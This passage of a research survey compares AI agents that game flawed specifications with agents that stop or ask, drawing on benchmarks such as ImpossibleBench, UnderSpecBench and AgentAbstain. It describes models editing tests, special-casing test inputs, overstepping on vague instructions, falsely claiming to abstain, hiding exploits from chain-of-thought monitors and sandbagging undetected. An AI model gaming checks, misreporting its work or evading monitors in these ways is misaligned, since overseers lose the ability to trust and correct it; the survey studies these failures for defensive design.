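*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what language models do when a task can't be completed honestly, and whether having a way to report the problem changes their behaviour. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real faults in large software projects. Each task has a written description of what the program should do and a set of tests to check it. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the description.

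In one-off versions, they changed the expected answer in a single test. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. For one range the right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. In conflicting versions, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so no consistent program could pass both. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the original solution or an unchanged program could still pass. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version, along with 103 from LiveCodeBench.

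The models had instructions to follow the description if it disagreed with the tests. Passing the tests therefore always meant breaking those instructions, so the pass rate was also the cheating rate. The models could work out what the user intended, so cheating was closer to a literal override than to a literal default.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted its calls and returned a different answer on the second one. GPT-5 once created a value that evaluated as equal to any text a test compared it with. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used several methods.

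Prompt wording made a large difference. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, and all four told the model not to modify the tests.

| Prompt | What else it told the model |
|---|---|
| A | Follow the description and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the description |
| C | Follow the description, point out any flawed tests, and treat a correct program as more important than passing them |
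| D | Follow the description, stop and explain if a test is flawed, and do not shape the code to pass it |

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with prompts A and B, but with prompt D, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. None of the prompts significantly changed performance on the original tasks. The prompt had less effect on cheating on SWE-bench, where replacing a strict prompt like D with a looser one like B raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

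GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks even when the prompt told it to stop if a test was flawed. One possible reason is that stopping didn't end the task. The models had a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received a message about the tests they had failed. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

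The researchers then let models that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which immediately ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have depended on their having no accepted way to give up. A designer can't assume that every model will use the option to give up, so other restrictions are still necessary. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating by all models to almost nothing, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cheat at different rates.

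Zhong and colleagues also asked two Claude models to read transcripts and identify the cheating. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench, but on SWE-bench Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, the task was to make a program use new option names instead of outdated ones, but the altered test required it to prefer an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and explained that this preserved compatibility with older programs. The monitor accepted the explanation and missed the cheating. The researchers say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

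### Stopping too often

Michaelson argues that King's account implies reference failure in far too many cases, because competent hearers with different perspectives can nearly always disagree. A system built on the same idea could have the same fault. If it stopped to ask whenever someone could imagine a second reading, it would stop at almost every instruction, and users would probably start answering its questions without reading them.

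Comparing actions instead of readings removes many of these stops, as the beer example shows, and investigating first removes more. An agent that finds a note saying the team has finished with the March branch no longer has to ask which of the five the user meant. The TiGanEval results showed that the evidence an agent needs is often already in the project. An agent should ask only after looking where a competent colleague would look.

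ImpossibleBench provides some evidence that a model can be given a way to stop without losing much performance on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tried the option on the original SWE-bench tasks, which have no planted contradiction, and it lowered performance by a relatively small amount. The cheating rate alone couldn't show this, because a model that asked for help with every task would never cheat. However, contradictory tests are an unusually clear reason to stop. A model that recognises them may still ask too many or too few questions when an instruction is merely vague.

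### Gaming the flag

Models can also learn to game a reward for asking for help. In ImpossibleBench, the models had not trained on the flag for requesting help, so they had never been rewarded for using it. Suppose a company trains a model with a reward of 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing and *f* for flagging the task as defective. If nobody checks the flags, a model that expects to solve a task without defects with probability *p* does better by flagging it whenever *f* is greater than *p*. With *f* at 0.3, the model would learn to report a defect in any task that it had less than a 30% chance of solving.

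Lowering *f* too far makes the model cheat on impossible tasks instead of flagging them. Suppose that a cheating solution always passes the tests, and that the model gets 0 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 65% of cheating, the best result on SWE-bench, cheating earns an average reward of 0.35. The reward for flagging must exceed 0.35 for the model to prefer it on an impossible task, but the model will then also flag solvable tasks that it has up to a 35% chance of solving. With the 89% detection rate on LiveCodeBench, that chance falls to 11%.

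A company could instead penalize cheating that the monitor catches. If the penalty is as large as the reward for passing, a cheating attempt averages −0.3 even at 65% detection, so a flag that earns 0 becomes the better choice. But the penalty would also fall on honest work that the monitor misjudged, and it would reward models for cheating in ways that the monitor misses. The explanation about compatibility shows what such cheating might look like.

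Checking the flags themselves may be easier. If a system reports that two tests contradict each other, an engineer can read both and see whether they do. If it lists five branches that fit the user's description, the user can check the list. The company could then reward only the flags that prove correct, checking a random sample if there are too many to read. A bare statement that the task was unclear is much harder to check, because it could be true of almost any task.

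## Which failure does less harm

Explicit failure, such as stopping to ask the user a question, can be safer than acting on the literal content of an unclear specification. An answer takes the user a minute, while a wrong deletion can destroy a company's database. Which option is safer depends on how likely the literal reading is to be right, how much damage a mistake would do, whether anybody answers, and what happens while the system waits.

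### A worked decision

Suppose that acting rightly is worth 10 and acting wrongly costs 200. Asking first and then acting rightly is worth 9, because the question takes up somebody's time. If the literal reading is right with probability *p*, acting on it is worth on average

10*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 210*p* − 200.

This is more than 9 only if *p* is above 209/210, or about 99.5%. If a wrong act loses only 5, the average is 15*p* − 5, and the threshold falls to 14/15, or about 93%. The loss from asking is so small here that the agent should ask even when it is fairly confident and a mistake would be minor.

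The thresholds change if nobody answers and the agent has to choose between acting and stopping.

| Cost of a wrong act | Alternative to acting | Value of the alternative | Act on the literal reading if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Ask and get an answer | 9 | 209/210 (99.5%) |
| 5 | Ask and get an answer | 9 | 14/15 (93.3%) |
| 200 | Stop, with no answer | 0 | 200/210 (95.2%) |
| 5 | Stop, with no answer | 0 | 1/3 (33.3%) |
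| 200 | Stop, when stopping does damage | −50 | 150/210 (71.4%) |

Neither failure does less harm in every setting. An agent that is 80% sure of the literal reading should ask for clarification if somebody will answer. If nobody will, it should stop when a wrong act would do 200 units of harm and stopping would do none, but act when a wrong act would do 5 units or when stopping would do 50.

An agent often can't know in advance whether it will get an answer. Suppose the chance of an answer is one half and a wrong act is worth −200. If stopping is worth 0, asking is worth 4.5 on average and the threshold is 97.4%. If stopping is worth −50, asking is worth −20.5 and the threshold falls to 85.5%. A flag like the one in ImpossibleBench is therefore worth much less in a system that nobody is watching.

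Software designers have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut estimated from each email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar when it was high. The thresholds could change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before opening one. It should act on weaker evidence when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

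LookOut also limited the harm from its mistakes. If it couldn't determine which day a meeting was on, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared, leaving the user about where they had started.

Some language models apply such thresholds badly. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six small models on choices between acting and holding back. In one case, a model decides whether to support a student who might drop out of university. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if it puts the risk at 100/1,100 (about 9%) or more. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just given.

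In half of the cases, the researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The right response was to say which cost was missing and make no decision. Without extra training or reasoning, the models correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11–43% of cases. Training on such cases raised this to at least 93% for five of the models and to 85% for the sixth. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models were fairly coherent. But even a coherent model needs to know the costs, and a user who types "delete the old branch" rarely says how bad it would be to delete the wrong one.

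### Why optimisation makes the literal reading less reliable

The probability *p* also depends on how hard the system searches for ways to satisfy the specification. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a result about proxies that omit something of value. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so a system can't keep increasing all of them. The system's proxy rewards more of some attributes and ignores at least one. The system keeps improving its proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or without end if there is none.

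If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score.

This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value might still be acceptable. The stronger result requires two more conditions:

- For any level of value to the person, the possible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
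- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough lowers the person's welfare below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whatever optimisation method the system uses. The first condition is also necessary, because without it a system could maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

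Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that none can fall below 0, that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and that the system raises these two equally while the other two fall equally.

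| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy at first raises the true value from 16 to 20, but further optimisation makes the site worse than it was at the start. The loss is limited here only because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0.

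Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem contains no probabilities, but it suggests that *p* falls as systems get stronger. Following the proxy literally is right if the system stops at 5 each, but wrong if it continues to the end. Safe use of a proxy with a weak system is therefore poor evidence that *p* will be high for a stronger one. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the damage begins, and it doesn't cover omitted attributes that use none of the resources the system needs.

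A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for the final goal and a smaller one for a means to it. After reaching the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in another state, which lowers its average reward. It therefore gets a higher average by staying at the means than by pursuing the goal.

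One remedy is to restrict what the system may change. If the system holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, and the proxy scores the other attributes as the person would, any rise in the proxy is a real gain. But the designer then has to protect attributes nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult. Another remedy is to limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, among others, for this approach.

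Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person revise the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. If the system may waste resources, the best outcome the person can guarantee is zero, by switching it off immediately. If it never wastes resources, the person can do better by rewarding whatever they currently care about most and changing the proxy as their priorities change. This guarantees improvement as long as the system doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions and some attributes still matter more than others.

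Damage can also fall on people whom the specification doesn't mention. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked. The agents' task scores would not have reflected the harm to Hugging Face.

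### What agents do when the target is unclear

UnderSpecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, measures the damage agents do when an instruction is incomplete. Each of its 69 task families comes from a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, making 2,208 prompts. They varied how clearly the user states the action (four levels), how precisely the user identifies the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would affect a contained area or a shared production system (two levels). The files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

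They tested five configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model run commands. A run counted as a safe success if the agent made only the intended change, and as overstepping if it changed a wrong object or did more than the task required.

| Configuration | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepping as a share of runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
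| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

In the paper's headline result, 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, 27.0–46.3% did. Two of the three models were also small.

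The precision of the target mattered most. Among runs that acted, vaguer targets cut safe success from 67.9% to 8.6% and raised wrong-object changes from 9.6% to 75.1%. Making the intended action less clear lowered safe success only from 50.9% to 29.4%.

These failures are silent guesses, not literal defaults, because a phrase like "the old one" has no single literal target. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much harm the literal default does, but they make guessing look very bad. An 8.6% chance of success is too low to justify acting, even by the lowest threshold calculated for a harmless stop. That threshold is a one-in-three chance, and it applies when a wrong act carries a penalty of 5 and nobody answers.

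The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). In the worked decision, increasing the harm of a mistake from 5 to 200 raises the threshold for acting from 33% to 95% when nobody answers, so an agent that took the stakes into account should have become noticeably more cautious. However, the benchmark compared only two levels of danger.

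The damage also depended on what the agents were working on. They exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a stored file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring tasks. In these areas, a command aimed at one service often goes through settings that control many others.

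Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not consistently so as the danger increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that several possible targets give an agent an obvious question to ask, whereas a dangerous command doesn't point to any missing fact. Codex-5.1-mini also asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user a question.

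The table below uses the values from the worked decision to compare the configuration that asked most with the one that asked least. Safe success counts as 10, an answered question counts as 9, and every overstep carries the same penalty. Other runs in which the agent did nothing count as 0, except in the last row, where they count as −50.

| Setting | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 |
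|---|---|---|
| A wrong act costs 200 and users answer | −47.9 | −88.8 |
| A wrong act costs 5 and users answer | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| A wrong act costs 5 and nobody answers | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| A wrong act costs 5, nobody answers, and stopping costs 50 | −25.0 | −7.1 |

DeepSeek-v4's readiness to act does much more harm when mistakes have serious consequences. It does less harm when the consequences are minor and nobody is available to answer questions, even though most of its actions overstep.

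The table also assumes that users think about their answers. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its tool Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are presumably correct, but some users may approve out of habit.

### When stopping is the dangerous act

Suppose a controller is cooling a chemical reactor, and the operator tells it to return to "the normal setting". The manual defines a normal setting, but the plant has used a different one for years. The controller can't tell which one the operator means, and the mixture will overheat if it stops cooling while it waits for an answer. If stopping does 50 units of harm, the wrong setting does 200 and the right one does none, the controller should follow the manual when it is more than 75% sure that the operator meant the manual's setting. If stopping is as harmful as choosing the wrong setting,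 any chance of being right favours acting.

If the controller asked the same question before the reaction started, the delay would do almost no harm, so an agent should look for unclear instructions before it begins an operation that it can't safely interrupt. The designer also has to specify what "stop" means once the operation is under way, since holding the current temperature may be safe even when switching off the cooling is not. The cautious planner used in inverse reward design relies on a similar choice, because a robot that stays put when it is uncertain is safe only where staying put does no harm.

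Asking for help can cause problems when many machines do it at once, as robotaxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already overcrowded streets.

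Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" and said it didn't appear to be a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when they are unsure, which works only if enough people are available to respond.

An agent that uses ordinary days to estimate its chance of getting an answer will therefore be too optimistic in an emergency, when many others are asking the same people for help. The harm from stopping also rises with the number of machines that stop. One stationary car is a nuisance, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger from hundreds of them in an earthquake, flood or fire. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed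 answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials and the company agreed that they relied too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes the cars better able to judge for themselves, which raises *p*, so they can ask fewer questions without accepting a greater risk of being wrong. During the blackout, the company also paused its service and directed cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb can wait for instructions without blocking an ambulance.

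## Which failure is easier to detect

An explicit failure is easier to detect than gaming because the system's own message reveals the problem. A robotaxi that stops at a dark junction is also obvious to everyone behind it. Gaming counts as success on the measure the designer is using, so a coding agent that games its tests produces the same passing result as one that did the work. Detecting gaming takes a second source of evidence. Popov and colleagues discovered the flipped brick by looking at what the arm did, because the reward alone indicated success.

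### Looking beyond the score

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) adds a second source of evidence, a hidden set of tests, to 30 large programming tasks. Each task gives the agent a written description and visible tests that check one feature at a time. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while the hidden tests run queries that do all three at once, which the description already requires. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

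Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. On tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. On tasks above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points when a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One program that was meant to be a compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

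Some of this was lack of ability rather than gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a program whose features work separately but not together may be the best the model could do. Both problems were equally hard to detect from the visible score.

Hidden tests can miss gaming too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back up to ten tests for each of 154 programming problems. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. Some genuine solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. A few attempts to write the expected answers into the code failed even the visible tests, so an auditor who examined only high-scoring programs would have overlooked them.

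### Which literal failures are easy to spot?

Literal failures are easiest to spot when the specification is short enough to read and the outcome is visible. Anyone who watches the CoastRunners boat circling in flames can see that it isn't racing, and an engineer can then find the reward for hitting targets. The failure in the flipped brick example is nearly as easy to spot.

Failures in a large program are hard to detect because nobody reads all the code, and the faults may appear only when a customer combines two features. Detection can be even harder in research tasks, because a missing control causes no error message, as the TiGanEval results suggested.

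Some kinds of exploit are also easier to detect than others. An edited test file appears in the list of changed files, but other exploits look wrong only to someone who knows what the task was for. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that meets a requirement by changing a time limit instead of making the code faster. Changing a time limit is often legitimate, so a reviewer has to know why the user made the request. Deshpande and colleagues found that language models were much worse at detecting exploits that depend on meaning than those visible in the form of the code, while human reviewers did well on both.

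### How much do monitors miss?

Companies can't pay people to read every record, so they often use another language model as a monitor. In ImpossibleBench, monitors caught only 42–65% of the cheating on large software projects. Deshpande and colleagues tested monitors on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained gaming. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it compared several sessions and 45% when it judged each one alone.

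Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for gamed sessions and one for honest sessions. An F1 score combines missed cases with false alarms, so these scores are not the share of gaming that the model caught. Random guessing on an even mix of gamed and honest sessions would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions under instructions to avoid obvious exploits, so monitors may do better on ordinary gaming.

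Monitors did much better in *EvilGenie*, where the problems were short. Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges. Three missed none of the known cases on problems with clear specifications, but all seven missed two or three on problems where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description. There were only 12 known cases in total, and the researchers just spot-checked the unflagged runs, so the judges may have missed others. The researchers thought there was a reasonable argument for GPT-5's classification in nearly all of its apparent errors on the ambiguous problems.

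A second monitor doesn't necessarily solve this, because both monitors can make the same mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used two models as judges, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a small set of mostly difficult cases that people had also labelled, the two judges agreed 23 times, but their shared verdict matched the human one in only 18 of those cases.

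### Comparing the two miss rates

An explicit failure is easy to detect only if the system recognises the problem and reports it. If an agent doesn't notice that five branches fit "the old branch", it deletes one and reports that the job is done. The user then has no more warning than if the agent had gamed a test. A fair comparison is therefore between gaming that monitors miss and unclear cases that systems fail to report.

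Suppose that one company runs 100 tasks with faulty specifications on a system that games all of them, and a monitor catches a share *d*. The number that go unnoticed is

100 × (1 − *d*).

Another company runs 100 tasks with unclear specifications on a system designed to fail explicitly. It reports a share *r* and guesses silently on the rest. A monitor can check those guesses too, and catches a share *g*, so the number that go unnoticed is

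100 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *g*).

All the figures below are invented.

| Gaming caught by the monitor (*d*) | Unclear cases reported by the system (*r*) | Silent guesses caught by the monitor (*g*) | Unnoticed gaming | Unnoticed guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 10 | 32 |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 50 | 32 |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 10 | 4 |

Gaming is easier to detect when the monitor is good and the system often fails to report, while explicit failure is easier to detect when the monitor is poor. When the monitor catches guesses as easily as gaming, as in the last row, the explicit design always leaves fewer cases unnoticed if it reports any, because the monitor has fewer left to find.

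That may be optimistic. Gaming a test often leaves something odd in the code, whereas deleting one of five branches takes an ordinary command. A monitor would have to look up the other four branches to see that the agent had guessed.

False alarms matter too. If either company also ran 900 tasks with nothing wrong and got false alarms on 5% of them, someone would have to read 45 needless reports. The reporting rate means little unless researchers also measure how often the system proceeds when it should.

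### How often do agents report a problem?

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both failures with 263 pairs of tasks. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built TiGanEval.) In each pair, one version gives the agent everything it needs, and the other changes a single detail so that the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

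The changes cover eight scenarios. The last column averages the published results for all 17 models, counting a pair only if the model handled both versions correctly.

| Scenario | Example | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Send "the patient's record", without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
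| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris on the day the user arrives there | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Post the user's salary to a company chat channel | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |
| Failure of an essential tool | The third step of four always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
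| Risk discovered during the task | A temporary folder contains files marked "do not delete" | 55% |

Only some of these examples involve an intention that the agent can't recover. The Slack request is clear, but the agent can't carry it out. Some of the examples are also debatable, since a traveller may well want to leave Paris on the day of arrival. Still, agents were better at noticing a missing tool than an ambiguous request, and explicit failure depends most on noticing ambiguity.

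Averaged across the models, agents abstained correctly on 59.1% of the tasks where they should have and passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted. The remaining 19.4% is an upper limit on needless abstention, because it also includes tasks that agents tried and failed. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most cautious. It abstained correctly on 79.0% of the tasks that called for abstention and passed 76.5% of those that called for action. Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on only 43.6% but passed 91.7%.

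Liu and colleagues also classified the outcomes of runs in which agents should have abstained. Each outcome's share is calculated from the pooled individual runs, so the first share differs slightly from the average above.

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld the action | Refused, asked or described the problem | 59.9% |
| Withheld the action | Gave no clear sign of abstaining | 17.8% |
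| Acted, or gave an answer it should have withheld | Gave no sign of a problem | 19.7% |
| Acted | Claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The agents in the second row did no damage, but a user might assume that the job was done. The third row includes silent guesses. The cases in the last row are rare but particularly misleading, because the user receives an explicit but false report of failure. Comparing the record of the agent's actions with its final statement exposed 98 of these 115 cases, so even an explicit report sometimes needs to be checked against other evidence.

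Agents often failed to report a problem even when they had the evidence. In scenarios where the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown the agent the problem. Agents were also about as likely to abstain from giving an unjustified answer as from making an unjustified change. Similarly, UnderSpecBench found that agents didn't consistently ask more often when the danger rose.

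The benchmark used another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge the agents' statements, and the main results come from one run per task. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed on 16.2% of the tasks where it should have abstained, although its overall accuracy changed much less. A system that reports an unclear instruction on one run may therefore guess silently on another run of the same instruction.

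Agents in this benchmark gave no clear warning in about 40% of the cases that called for one. ImpossibleBench monitors missed a roughly similar share of cheating on large projects, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison. A designer therefore can't make explicit failure reliably visible just by asking for it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads these steps can find evidence that isn't in the final code. For example, if Claude Opus 4.1 had written in its chain of thought that it was shaping its code to pass the faulty ImpossibleBench test, a monitor would have had good grounds for rejecting its explanation about compatibility.

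However, the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this mismatch. It also cites MonitorBench, a benchmark in which monitoring worked less well when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. This suggests that an exploit requiring a long plan would be easier to detect from the reasoning than one that just copies an expected answer.

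Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful for detecting gaming. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point, honest failure earns 0, and training subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions the exploit. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the exploit, which earns 0, or by leaving it out of the reasoning, which still earns 1, so training favors concealment. If mentions of exploits then disappear, a monitor can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the gaming has stopped.

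Monitorability, the extent to which reasoning reveals such behaviour, can fall from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

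OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

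This could mean that Astra behaves better, or that it behaves the same but writes less incriminating reasoning. A monitor that relies on such reasoning would raise fewer flags in either case. Separating the two explanations requires evidence from actions, such as hidden tests and records of changed files. OpenAI also concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

Some of the reasoning may not be in readable text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a method that leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language, so people can't easily monitor it. The Information first reported this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused the publication of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the method.

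### Acting first and disclosing afterwards

Designers can ask a model about its behavior as well as monitor it from the outside. In one method, called a confession, the model completes the task and then separately states whether it followed the letter of its instructions and whether it followed their spirit. An agent that gamed a test might state that its program passes the test but doesn't do what the description specified.

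Acting on the literal content and then confessing differs from both the literal default and explicit failure. Unlike ordinary gaming, it comes with a warning, but the confession can't prevent the damage if the action was deleting a database. Confession therefore suits work that somebody will inspect before using, such as a fast kernel, much better than actions that take effect immediately. It can also reveal a literal override, which a system could never truthfully report as an unclear instruction.

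The main difficulty is giving the model an incentive to report its exploits. If it loses the reward for passing the tests when it reports an exploit, training will favour not reporting whenever a monitor is unlikely to catch the exploit. A designer could instead score the report separately, only for accuracy, and leave the task reward unchanged. But this requires knowing what the model did, so researchers would need to plant a flaw or check the work themselves in at least some training tasks. Even then, the model might learn to report only the kinds of exploit that they can recognise.

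When METR questioned o3, the model admitted the kernel exploit but defended its exploits on some other tasks. An auditor who relied on o3's answers would have found the kernel exploit and missed the others.

More general questions about behaviour are even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own behaviour from an abstract description of a situation, and none of the three ways of asking produced strong predictions. Direct self-reports also understated harmful behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general mostly corrected this, which suggests that the models attributed bad behaviour more readily to other systems than to themselves.

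A confession has an advantage over such a prediction because the model can consult the record of what it has just done. But the agents that acted and then claimed to have abstained had that record too, so having it does not guarantee an accurate confession. A designer can require each confession to name the file, test or command involved, so that a person or program can check it against the log. This catches false details, but exploits that the model leaves out still have to be found another way.

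## Which failure is easier to correct

A hidden test or a confession can reveal that a system has gamed its specification, and this kind of literal failure usually shows designers what to change. When the arm flips the red brick, they learn that their reward left out which way up the brick should be, and they can add it. An explicit failure leaves less to undo because the system hasn't acted, but the work can't continue until somebody answers the system's question.

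### Amending the Lego reward

Suppose the designers start with the simplified reward, which is the height of the centre of the red brick's bottom face. They amend it each time the arm finds a way round it. Both bricks have height h and are wider than they are high.

The first amendment rewards height only when the red brick's top face is higher than its bottom face, so a flipped brick now earns nothing. But the arm can prop the red brick against the blue one like a ramp, with one bottom edge on the table and the opposite edge on top of the blue brick. Its top face is still higher than its bottom face, and the centre of the bottom face is h/2 above the table, so the arm earns half the full reward without stacking anything.

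The second amendment replaces the height reward with a check. The arm earns 1 if the red brick's top face is higher than its bottom face and the bottom face is level with the blue brick's top face, and 0 otherwise. This rules out the ramp, but the arm can turn the *blue* brick upside down and stand the red one next to it. The blue brick's top face and the red brick's bottom face are then both on the table, so they are level and the arm earns 1.

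| Position of the bricks | Original reward | After the first amendment | After the second amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stacked on blue | h | h | 1 |
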